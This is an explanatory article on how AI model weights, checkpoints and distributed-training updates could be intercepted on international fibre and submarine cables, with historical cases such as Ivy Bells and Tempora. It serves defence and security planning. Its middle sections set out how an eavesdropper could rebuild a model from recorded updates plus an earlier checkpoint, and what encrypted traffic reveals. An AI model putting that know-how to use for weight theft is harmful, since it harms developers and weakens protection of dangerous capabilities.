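# Intercepting AI model checkpoints in transit over international links and submarine cables

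## What travels between AI sites and where it can be copied

A trained AI model is a set of files that its developer can copy from one data centre to another. When the data centres are in different countries, the files travel over networks that other companies run and other governments regulate. They usually cross the seabed for part of the way, since submarine fibre-optic cables carry nearly all data between continents. Interception in transit means copying the files on that journey, without breaking into either data centre.

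States have intercepted traffic on international cables since the telegraph age. AI models are a recent target, and unusually small for their value. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, yet such a model takes up only terabytes of storage. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks began with people who had been given the files, so neither involved a tapped line. Concern about cables rests instead on states' past interception of other traffic and on how AI companies now move their models.

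### What the files contain

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. RAND concentrated on weights because they condense all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove the safety training a developer puts in before release.

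Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and chips fail, so developers periodically save the state of the run in a copy called a checkpoint. During training, a checkpoint usually holds the optimizer state as well as the weights. With Adam, the most common training algorithm, this state is two running averages for every weight: one of the gradient (the direction in which recent data push that weight) and one of the gradient's square, which tracks how large those pushes have been. A run cannot be restarted successfully without the optimizer state, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving such runs. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes large spikes and noisy updates when training resumes without it.

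The optimizer state is probably less useful to a thief than its size suggests. Anyone can run a model from the weights alone, and companies routinely adapt published models that come without the optimizer state. It would matter most to a rival who wanted to resume the original training run. Other contents of a checkpoint may be more useful. *LLMTailor* mentions configuration files, which would spare a thief much of the work of inferring the architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

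Developers send these files abroad for several reasons. A company that wants to answer users in Europe or Asia from a nearby data centre needs a complete copy of the weights there, and a fresh one with each release. Some customers run a model on their own premises, so the developer has to send them a copy. Backups guard against the loss of a site, though RAND warns that backup copies and forgotten training checkpoints often get weaker protection than the main copy. Uber, for instance, lost user data to attackers who found database backups in a less secure environment. Developers may also spread a training run over several sites because local power is limited or, as *CrossPipe* (2025) notes along with the power limits, because cloud customers often cannot get a large block of chips in one region. A developer who finds power or chips in another country has to move checkpoints there and back.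 Sites that train together also exchange data during the run, such as the fresh weights sent to a second data centre in *TensorHub* (2026).

### The route of one transfer

Suppose a developer sends a checkpoint from a data centre in Virginia to one in Spain. A storage server in Virginia reads the file, cuts it into packets and sends them through the building's internal network to a router at the site's edge. The developer runs this equipment or rents it from a cloud company. Copying the file here would take a break-in or an insider, and most AI security work is meant to prevent that kind of theft.

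After the edge router, traffic travels over the backhaul, the land fibre that runs to the coast, which a telecoms carrier normally owns. The developer may buy ordinary capacity or lease a dedicated link, which is either a whole fibre or one wavelength of light on a fibre that also carries other customers' traffic. A dedicated link keeps other customers' data off the channel, but the carrier's staff can still reach the fibre, as can anyone else with access to a duct, equipment hut or exchange along the way.

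The fibre enters a landing station at the coast, where equipment combines the wavelengths of many customers, feeds them into the submarine cable and powers the amplifiers on the seabed. The cable's owner or a local carrier runs the building, generally under a licence from the coastal state. Landing stations are attractive to eavesdroppers because all of a cable's traffic passes through one known address. A government with legal power over the operator can also order it to cooperate, rather than intercept the traffic without its knowledge.

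The cable belongs to a consortium of carriers or, increasingly, to a large technology company. No one can guard thousands of kilometres of seabed, but copying traffic there takes ships or submarines and specialist crews, so only a few states could plausibly do it. The checkpoint then comes ashore at a Spanish landing station, crosses Spanish backhaul and reaches the site's edge. The most important difference between these last stretches and the otherwise similar American ones is that a different government licenses the operators and can give them orders.

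The developer controls at most the two ends of the route, and only one if a partner runs the foreign site. When a cable breaks, carriers move its traffic to other cables, which may land in a third country. To know which states can reach a transfer, the developer needs to know the backup routes as well as the normal one.

### Sizes and times

Transfer time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the link. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. Long-distance fibre systems commonly carry 400 gigabits per second on one wavelength, which is fast enough to send the weights in 40 seconds.

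A full training checkpoint is larger because it includes the optimizer's data. *TierCheck* (2026), another paper on saving training runs, gives the sizes for the Adam optimizer. Chips compute with 16-bit weights (2 bytes each), while Adam keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of each weight (4 bytes) and two running averages (4 bytes each). Adam's data therefore takes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for a trillion weights, which takes four minutes to send. A developer who also saves the 16-bit copy sends 14 TB, seven times the size of the plain model, which agrees with the ratio in *LLMTailor*. The 16-bit copy is redundant because software can recreate it by rounding the master copy.

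The 12-byte figure depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a newer one, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, according to the memory counts in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025). This lowers the total to about 8 bytes. *Dion3* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained with Muon at the scale of a trillion weights.

Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the world's largest open-weight system, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB, or a little over half a byte per weight. The download is smaller than the file for the trillion-weight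 example, although Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights.

| What crosses the link | Bytes per weight | Size | Time at 400 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | 40 s |
| 1 trillion weights, Muon training state | about 8 | 8 TB | 2 min 40 s |
| 1 trillion weights, Adam training state | 12 | 12 TB | 4 min |
| Kimi K3 as published | about 0.56 | 1.56 TB | 31 s |
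| 2.8 trillion weights, 16-bit | 2 | 5.6 TB | 1 min 52 s |
| 2.8 trillion weights, Adam training state | 12 | 33.6 TB | 11 min 12 s |

These times assume that the transfer has the channel to itself and runs at the full rate, that packet headers and repeated packets take up no capacity, and that the disks at both ends keep up. On a busy link, a transfer might get a tenth of the capacity, and the 40 seconds would become nearly seven minutes. The conclusion still holds with a slowdown of about that size.

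Much thinking about weight theft treats the size of the weights as a protection. RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. It listed hardware limits on a site's output rate among the measures against state attackers, though the experts it interviewed argued heatedly over whether such limits work. Size does help against a thief who has broken into a site and must smuggle the weights out. If the limits and the need to hide leave that thief 10 megabits per second, 2 TB takes more than 18 days to send, and defenders could notice on any of them. Compression is weakening even this protection. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open model sixteenfold with little loss of quality, and they estimate that such methods could cut a theft from months to days.

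A tap on the developer's own transfer avoids the limit, because the developer has to send this traffic out at high speed and in full precision for the second site to get the model. The eavesdropper sends nothing from inside the site, so its monitors have no unusual traffic to catch. However, the eavesdropper has to find the right channel among the hundreds that a modern cable can carry, and record 50 gigabytes a second while the transfer lasts. A developer can make this harder by splitting a file across several cables, so that a tap on one yields only a fraction of it. How much that helps is unclear. RAND, writing about a different attack, left open whether a portion of a model's weights would be useful to a thief.

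### What encryption hides

Encryption is therefore the main defence on the parts of the route the developer does not control, and how much it protects depends heavily on where it starts and stops.

Link encryption scrambles all traffic at one end of a link and restores it at the other, but the term "encrypted link" can refer to a whole route or to separately encrypted stretches of it. If the developer puts an inline network encryptor (a hardware box that encrypts all traffic leaving a site) at the edge of its Virginia site and another in Spain, the carriers and both landing stations handle only scrambled data. If each carrier encrypts its own stretch instead, the data become readable wherever two stretches meet, which may be inside a landing station.

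With end-to-end encryption, the sending server encrypts the file and only the receiving server can decrypt it, so the file stays encrypted even on the two sites' internal networks. Someone watching the line can still see the packets' addresses and the timing and volume of the traffic. They could notice 12 TB moving between two AI sites at regular intervals and guess what it was. Link encryption hides the addresses, and some equipment also pads the stream so that a busy line looks the same as an idle one. Developers can use both kinds of encryption at once.

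Either kind normally combines a bulk cipher with a key exchange. The bulk cipher, such as AES-256, encrypts the terabytes of data. It is fast, and both ends must hold the same secret 256-bit key. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so trying them all is hopeless, and nobody has published a practical shortcut. The key exchange lets the two ends first agree on that key over a line that others may be monitoring.

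In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the classic method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can tap. Both ends openly agree on two numbers, say 23 and 5. Virginia secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Spain secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Virginia then raises 19 to the sixth power, Spain raises 8 to the fifteenth, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19, but must work out one of the secret exponents to get to 2. That is quick with numbers this small, but no publicly known method on today's computers can do it in a useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

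The key exchange and the cipher can fail separately. An eavesdropper who solves the exchange gets the key without attacking the cipher, which is why some states may record traffic now and wait for better computers. Each end also needs to prove its identity during the exchange. Otherwise, an operator in the middle who can alter traffic as well as copy it could run one exchange with Virginia and another with Spain, and read everything sent between them.

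A thief who has recorded an encrypted 2 TB transfer needs only the key to recover the model, and an AES-256 key is 32 bytes long. RAND makes a similar point about side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from a machine's electrical or acoustic emissions. Many experts think these attacks are far too slow to steal a model's weights, but they can leak a key that decrypts them. An attacker with both a tap on the cable and limited access to one of the sites is therefore much better placed than an attacker with only one of the two.

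### RAND's attackers and security levels

Which of these threats a developer should worry about depends on the attacker. RAND's framework sorts attacks by "operational capacity", a rough measure of the people, time and money behind one operation, and pairs each category with the security level (SL) that would probably stop it. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the categories and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, though the older names remain common.

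| Category | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | one person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
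| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Only the descriptions of OC4 and OC5 include "interception of communication infrastructure" among the attacker's resources. That fits the route from Virginia to Spain, where most of the places where data could be copied belong to carriers or are under the sea.

RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal weights covers eavesdropping and wiretaps, including taps on phone lines, ethernet cables and the internet backbone. RAND says such a tap could capture the weights in transit or be one step in a larger attack, such as collecting passwords or keys. The entry gives no example of a tapped cable; its examples are laser microphones and a flaw in the Zoom video-call software. RAND also reports that its experts disagreed widely about this group of attacks, far more than about ordinary hacking.

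Under RAND's scheme, developers at SL2 and above should encrypt weights in transit and not move them over public channels. At SL5, RAND adds a completely isolated network for storing weights and strict limits on its outside connections. A draft standard for SL5 also forbids direct network links between the sites that hold the most sensitive weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards it, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but called this a personal assessment because companies do not publish this information.

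RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign service that steals in secret. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time than the analysis implies if they are based in countries whose own services use state power against targets on their soil. A developer headquartered in a safer country takes on some of that difficulty when it puts a copy of its weights in one of those countries, because the local state has authority over the landing station, the backhaul and the building where the weights are decrypted.

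## Training one model across several sites

A developer who trains one model at several sites sends parts of it over the links every few seconds or minutes throughout the run, while a developer who sends only finished models abroad exposes one large file at each release. The data a tap would collect depends on how the sites divide the work.

### What crosses the links

The simplest arrangement is to train in one place and copy checkpoints to another, as a backup or so that training can move there. Each copy is a complete checkpoint, usually including the optimizer state, and the link carries nothing between copies.

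Sites that work on the same run simultaneously have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. The standard way is to exchange gradients at every training step. Each site computes a gradient from different text, then all the sites average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. This takes one number per weight per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the gradients for a model of 32 billion weights at 128 gigabytes (GB) in 32-bit precision. A model of a trillion weights has 2 terabytes (TB) of gradients even at 16 bits. If a step takes ten seconds, two sites need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, or four wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second.

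Microsoft has built a network for this kind of traffic. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, and work together on single training runs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip shares its results with all the others before they all update the model together, and that a slow connection leaves chips idle. Microsoft spread the work over distant sites because land and power were limited. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some of it new and some bought years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a speed of 800 gigabits per second for connections between chips inside a site. Neither announcement gives the speed of the link between sites or names the training algorithm, so the volume of Fairwater's long-distance traffic is not public.

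DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the volume of data sent between sites by exchanging it less often. Each site trains alone for many steps, and then the sites share how far their weights have moved since the last exchange and average those movements. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 at both sites and after 100 steps is 0.54 at one and 0.52 at the other. The movements are +0.04 and +0.02, which average to +0.03. Adding that average directly would give both sites 0.53, but DiLoCo first passes it to a second optimizer, which scales it and adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds. Miahi and Belilovsky used a scale of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9.

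The US company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over 42 days in late 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the machines trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged the changes in their weights, rounded to 8 bits. One full set of changes is 10 GB, and the links between the machines ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second.

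Google's newest version needs even less capacity at any one moment. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations with eight data centres, it required 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for step-by-step exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method splits the weights into 24 fragments and synchronizes one at each step, so the whole model is synchronized every 24 steps. A program called the syncer merges the fragment from whichever sites are ready and returns the result, so no site waits for the others. Google used the method to train a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Step-by-step exchange over the same links was more than ten times slower, though Douillard and colleagues call this a "somewhat contrived comparison" because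 they had not reserved any extra bandwidth.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results, divides the work differently. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power, and machines far from the training cluster can do it if they regularly receive updated weights. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion weights in one trusted cluster and sent its weights to contributors' machines around the world, which sent back the text they generated. Each broadcast carried 62 GB through relay servers and took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second.

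In 2026 several groups stopped sending weights that had not changed. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights stay the same from one reinforcement-learning step to the next in the 16-bit format that chips compute with. In that format a weight near 0.5 can change only in steps of about 0.004, while a typical reinforcement-learning update is about 0.000003. The trainer adds up these small updates in a 32-bit master copy, and it may take hundreds of them to change the 16-bit weight. Their method, PULSE, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. In a live run over the public internet, a model with 7 billion weights needed 108 megabytes (MB) per update instead of 14 GB. They also applied the idea to DiLoCo exchanges between trainers, which fell from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per trainer.

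*AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several similar systems, including SparrowRL, which works over wide-area networks. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a commercial one at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's clusters in different places rebuild the weights of the Composer 2 model from a chain of changes in shared cloud storage.

### Runs inside one country and runs across borders

| Run | Route | Weights | What crosses the link | Volume and frequency |
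|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater | Wisconsin to Atlanta | not public | results of each step | not public |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | four US regions | 12 billion | one of 24 fragments | every step, at 2–5 Gbit/s |
| INTELLECT-1 | five countries on three continents | 10 billion | accumulated movements | a 10 GB set every 38 minutes |
| INTELLECT-2 | one cluster to machines worldwide | 32 billion | complete weights | 62 GB per round |
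| PULSE live run | public internet, worldwide | 7 billion | changed weights only | 108 MB per update |

Google's run and Fairwater both stayed inside the United States, where Microsoft plans to add more sites. No foreign state has legal authority over a landing station or carrier on a route within the country, though a foreign intelligence service could try to tap the fibre secretly.

The runs that crossed borders were open projects. Prime Intellect published both INTELLECT models, along with the intermediate checkpoints of the first, and the PULSE run started from models that anyone can download. The largest run, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections and let anyone take part. Its participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's worldwide storage service, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff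 in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Anyone could get these models without tapping a cable. Cursor's system is more relevant to interception because Composer 2 is a commercial model, but *SparseRL-Sync* does not name the countries where Cursor's clusters are.

The open runs are evidence that a company could train across a border without laying its own fibre. The capacity needed grows with the number of weights, so a model with trillions of weights would need far more than 0.84 gigabits per second. It would still need a small fraction of the capacity that step-by-step exchange requires, and a developer could lease that much on an existing submarine cable.

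The lower bandwidth also makes the traffic cheaper to record. A link running all day at 198 gigabits per second carries about 2,100 TB, and storing that much every day of a months-long training run would be expensive. At 0.84 gigabits per second, it carries about 9 TB a day, which fits on one hard disk.

### From recorded updates to a working model

Suppose an eavesdropper could read everything on the link. A checkpoint copy contains the whole model, and so does each of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts. Updates contain only changes, but the final weights equal any earlier checkpoint plus all the updates made since. A model with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic:

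| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| Update 1 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Update 2 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Update 3 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Sum of updates | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Final weights | 0.49 | −1.16 | 0.27 |

An eavesdropper who has the starting checkpoint and all three updates can add up each column to get the exact final model. One who has only the updates knows that weight B rose by 0.04 but not that it started at −1.20, so cannot run the model. One who has the checkpoint but missed update 2 gets 0.48, −1.19 and 0.29, each off by the missing update. In a run of thousands of rounds, a copy missing one update would probably still work well. Google's sites routinely work with fragments up to 24 steps out of date, and the models they train match conventionally trained ones.

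Updating a stolen checkpoint from real training traffic takes more than addition. In step-by-step exchange, the sites send gradients, and the Adam optimizer turns each gradient into an update using two running averages and a learning rate. An eavesdropper would therefore want the optimizer state as well as the weights, or enough recorded gradients to rebuild it. With Adam's default settings, the influence of an old gradient on the slower average shrinks by a factor of 0.999 at each step and falls below 1% after about 4,600 steps. A recording that starts some 5,000 steps before the stolen checkpoint would therefore be enough, if the eavesdropper could also work out the learning rates. With DiLoCo, the eavesdropper would have to work out the settings of the second optimizer. There are few of these, researchers publish the usual values, and an eavesdropper can test a guess by checking whether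 the resulting model produces sensible text.

A tap on one link may also capture less than the full exchange. INTELLECT-1's machines passed their weight changes round a ring that ran from the United States to Europe, then to Asia and back. In a ring exchange, the machines divide the data into as many pieces as there are machines. A running total for each piece travels round the ring as each machine adds its share, and then the finished totals travel round again. With two sites, a tap that reads both directions captures every finished total. With INTELLECT-1's maximum of 14 machines, a tap on the Atlantic crossing alone would capture nearly everything, with finished totals for 13 pieces and a total for the last piece missing only one machine's share.

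With Google's newest design, an eavesdropper may not need to find a starting checkpoint. The sites send fragments of the weights themselves to the syncer, which sends back merged fragments. If the syncer runs in another country, 24 steps of traffic contain every weight in the model. Douillard and colleagues also split the syncer into parts, one for each site. If each part runs next to its site, the long-distance links carry only the differences that the parts exchange. Douillard and colleagues appear to assume this second layout in their bandwidth estimates.

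PULSE messages contain only the weights that changed, and give their new values instead of the differences. A message about weight B in the table would contain −1.16. Even an eavesdropper without a checkpoint therefore learns about 1% of the model's weights from each message, and can collect more from later ones. However, Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, so the messages alone would probably leave most of the model unknown.

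The eavesdropper then needs a starting checkpoint, and there are several ways to get one. The run may send one over the same link. INTELLECT-1 grew from 4 machines to 14, and each new machine downloaded the weights and optimizer state from another in 30 to 60 minutes. In Google's system, a site that has been offline too long requests the same files from a healthy site, which may be far away. It stores the updates that arrive during the download, then applies them to catch up. An eavesdropper would apply recorded updates to a checkpoint in the same way, so this recovery procedure shows that the reconstruction works.

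The starting point may also be public. INTELLECT-2 began from QwQ-32B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. Any company that adapts an open-weight model in this way should treat its updates as equivalent to the finished model. A run that starts from scratch begins with random numbers, which software generates from a short seed. Someone who recorded every update from the first step would also need the seed and the code to recreate those starting numbers, so the finished model is much harder to reconstruct.

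Finally, the eavesdropper might steal an old checkpoint from somewhere else. RAND warns that forgotten training checkpoints often get weak protection, which is more serious when updates can be intercepted. Six months into a run, the developer may regard an early checkpoint as nearly worthless, but anyone who has recorded the later updates can use it to build the current model.

### Which messages need protection

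Updates need the same protection as full checkpoints for as long as the finished model is worth stealing. If a developer encrypts updates more weakly because they are only differences, the secrecy of the current model depends on nobody ever obtaining an earlier checkpoint from the same run. The developer should also encrypt updates and checkpoints under different keys, so that a single leaked key does not expose both.

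The text that comes back from reinforcement-learning machines is sensitive too. It reveals much about the tasks the model is learning, and a rival could train another model to imitate the answers it contains. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for defence against the most capable states, lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. It also limits how fast data may leave the isolated enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights, and requires developers to move anything over that limit on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" as a result.

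Several of these systems also store training traffic in transit. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept the last five checkpoints, and Cursor and the Covenant project used cloud storage. Link encryption protects data only as far as the relay or storage service, so weights that pass through one need end-to-end encryption. INTELLECT-1's machines sent data directly to one another through an encrypted virtual private network (VPN), but Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues found that the VPN slowed transfers between continents. They suspected its routing rather than the encryption. A developer under pressure to keep expensive chips busy might still want to remove the VPN.

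### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Even perfect encryption leaves the volume and timing of traffic visible, unless the equipment pads the stream. On one of INTELLECT-1's links, an observer would have seen a burst roughly every 38 minutes. With 14 machines in the ring, each one sends almost 19 GB per exchange, made up of nearly one full set of running totals and nearly one of finished totals. An observer who assumed one byte per weight could calculate that the model had 10 billion weights. Assuming two bytes would give 5 billion, so the estimate depends on guessing the compression correctly. With PULSE, the estimate would be much worse, because the size of a message depends mostly on how many weights changed.

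Other events would be easier to spot. A transfer several times larger than usual, on a link that otherwise carries regular bursts, suggests that a new site is joining and downloading a checkpoint. An eavesdropper would most want to record this transfer. When the bursts stop for good, the run has probably ended, and a release may follow.

Burst length is a less reliable clue. The median INTELLECT-1 exchange took 103 seconds among machines in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds worldwide. Distance clearly mattered, but some worldwide exchanges took up to twice the median because internet connections varied so much.

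Google's design is meant to save bandwidth, but it also hides more. Douillard and colleagues compared ways of splitting a model into fragments. Splitting by layer can leave some steps with nothing to send, and splitting by tensor (a single block of weights) gives fragments of very different sizes. Either pattern would repeat every cycle, so an observer could learn something about the model's structure from it. The version the researchers chose makes the fragments nearly equal, except that in the models they measured, the table that represents the vocabulary gets its own, much larger fragment. In principle, an observer could use that fragment to time the 24-step cycle.

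Researchers have long used the size, direction and timing of packets to identify which websites people visit over encrypted connections. More recently, a few have tried this on AI training, all in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a method for recognizing a model's architecture from encrypted traffic. *FLARE* (2025) applies the idea to Wi-Fi and distinguishes broad types of network, such as those designed for images and those designed for sequences. It also warns that the dataset and training software shape the traffic, which makes the architecture harder to isolate. *FLINT* (2026), which uses 5G radio signals, finds that coarse communication statistics cannot distinguish modern families of models.

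These experiments concern phones and other small devices, not data centres that send the work of thousands of chips through one encrypted link. The inferences about INTELLECT-1 and Google's fragments are therefore calculated from published designs, and nobody in these studies has carried out such an attack. A run's size and schedule are probably the easiest things to learn, and its architecture is much harder.

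Padding would hide most of these clues. It would cost little on dedicated fibre like Fairwater's, since the company pays for the fibre whether or not it carries data. It would use up much of the bandwidth that DiLoCo and PULSE save over shared capacity.

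## Taps on submarine cables: Ivy Bells, Tempora and the station in Oman

An eavesdropper who wants checkpoints, updates or only the timing of bursts must first get access to the fibre. States have done this by working on submarine cables at sea and by copying traffic where the cables come ashore. Leaked documents and official inquiries describe the copying on shore in some detail. The best public account of tapping at sea concerns an operation that began in 1971.

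### Ivy Bells

In the early 1970s the US government learned of a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. It connected the submarine base at Petropavlovsk with the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Vladivostok. The Soviet Union claimed the sea as its own territory, barred foreign ships from it and had laid sound detectors on the seabed. In October 1971 the submarine USS *Halibut* entered the sea anyway, and its divers found the cable 120 metres down and fixed a 6-metre recording device around it. The US Navy ran the operation, codenamed Ivy Bells, with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

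The cable carried electrical signals through metal wires, and the changing current produced a magnetic field that equipment outside the casing could pick up, so the divers did not have to cut into it. Each month divers collected the tapes and left new ones, so the recordings could be weeks old before the NSA heard them. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later built devices that drew power from radioactive decay and could store a year of traffic. On one mission, a storm stranded another submarine, USS *Seawolf*, on the seabed, and the crew almost had to scuttle it.

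The Soviet navy trusted the cable so much that it sent most conversations over it unencrypted. The navy owned the cable, both ends were on Soviet soil, and its ships patrolled the water in between. Few AI developers will ever have a dedicated link as well protected as that one.

The device was built to fall away if a repair crew raised the cable, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet navy never found it unaided. In January 1980 Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee with $65,000 of debts, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell what he remembered. He told the KGB about Ivy Bells, reportedly for $5,000. In 1981 American satellites showed Soviet ships anchored over the site, and when USS *Parche* came to recover the device, it was gone. A Moscow museum later put it on display. The Americans did not identify Pelton until a KGB colonel defected in 1985.

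### Fibre at sea

Nobody has published a comparable account of a tap on a fibre cable at sea. *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020), a study of leaked documents by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, cites an older report to the European Parliament on secret American and British taps on submarine cables. The group itself concludes that arrangements with telecoms companies now appear to have largely replaced such operations. Press reports say the submarine USS *Jimmy Carter*, which entered service in 2005, can tap fibre cables, but the US Navy has not confirmed this. The lack of a public account or confirmation is weak evidence either way, since the Soviet Union might never have learned of Ivy Bells without Pelton.

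The engineering is certainly harder than it was in 1971. Light stays inside a glass fibre, so a device around the outside of the cable would pick up nothing useful. A crew would have to reach the glass, which lies inside a metal conductor that carries several thousand volts to the amplifiers on the seabed. If seawater touched the conductor, it would cause a fault that the operator would notice at once.

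The crew would then have to find the right channel. FLAG Atlantic 1, a cable between the United States and Europe that opened in 2001, is old and small by current standards. It has six pairs of fibres, each with room for at least 40 wavelengths, which makes at least 240 channels in each direction.

Getting the copied data home may be the hardest problem. One wavelength of 400 gigabits per second carries about 4,300 terabytes (TB) a day in each direction. A device that recorded all the traffic in one direction and waited a month for a submarine, as in Ivy Bells, would need about 130,000 TB of storage. That is more than 4,000 of today's large hard disks, all of which would need power and protection from seawater. A second cable from the tap to a friendly shore would remove the need for storage, but laying it would be a large construction project on a seabed that other navies watch. Someone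 who wanted only checkpoints could store far less, but the seabed equipment would have to identify them without an analyst.

### Tempora

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, avoided these problems by copying traffic on land in a programme called Tempora. The agency ran trials from 2008 and put the system into operation in 2011. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013.

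An interview published by the London School of Economics describes the tap as an optical splitter, a component that diverts part of the light into a second fibre while the rest continues to its destination. Telecoms companies installed the equipment. According to Open Rights Group, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* named seven that cooperated: BT, Verizon Business, Vodafone Cable, Global Crossing, Level 3, Viatel and Interoute. Their agreements gave GCHQ at least 114 access points to 63 submarine cables or landing stations. In 2010 GCHQ could reach 592 channels of 10 gigabits per second each, and could send about a tenth of that capacity home for analysis.

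Obermaier, Moltke and colleagues (2014) found in the leaked documents that Cable & Wireless, which Vodafone bought in 2012, owned or leased capacity on 29 of the 63 cables and supplied almost 70% of the data GCHQ could access. GCHQ paid the company about £6 million in February 2009 alone and set aside £20.3 million for it in a 2010 budget. The Intercept (2014) reported that the company told GCHQ of new opportunities to tap traffic, and that a GCHQ employee worked full time within the company. Vodafone responded that it obeys warrants and does no more than the law requires.

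GCHQ could not keep everything it copied, so it filtered the traffic. GCHQ (2012) described the method in an internal page that later leaked. The system blocked high-volume, low-value traffic such as file-sharing downloads and let through broad categories such as web browsing, email, chat and VPN connections. It stored the full content of what remained for three working days and the metadata (records of who communicated with whom, and when) for 30 days. Analysts could search this store, which GCHQ called an internet buffer, and look back at traffic that had seemed unimportant when it passed. About 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA had access.

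Press coverage overstated Tempora's size. SiliconANGLE (2013), summarising another outlet's report, said that the system gathered 21 million gigabytes a day and kept the data for a month. By mid-2011 GCHQ had probes on just over 200 links of 10 gigabits per second, and 200 such links at full speed would carry 21.6 million gigabytes a day. The press figure therefore looks like the total capacity of the tapped links. According to GCHQ's own page of May 2012, 46 links fed the buffers, less than a quarter of the number with probes.

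The legal authority came from the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA) of 2000, which allowed a minister to sign one general warrant for "external" communications, those with at least one end outside Britain. The existing warrants did not let GCHQ store everything for later examination, according to The Register's *Revealed*, so in 2009 it persuaded the foreign secretary, David Miliband, to sign a new one. The new warrant covered the political intentions of foreign powers, terrorism, weapons proliferation, mercenaries and serious financial fraud. Once a warrant was in force, officials could target anyone overseas who they thought fell within its terms. A foreign company's AI model does not obviously fit that list, but ministers could at any time change the certificates that defined the purposes, which the government has never published.

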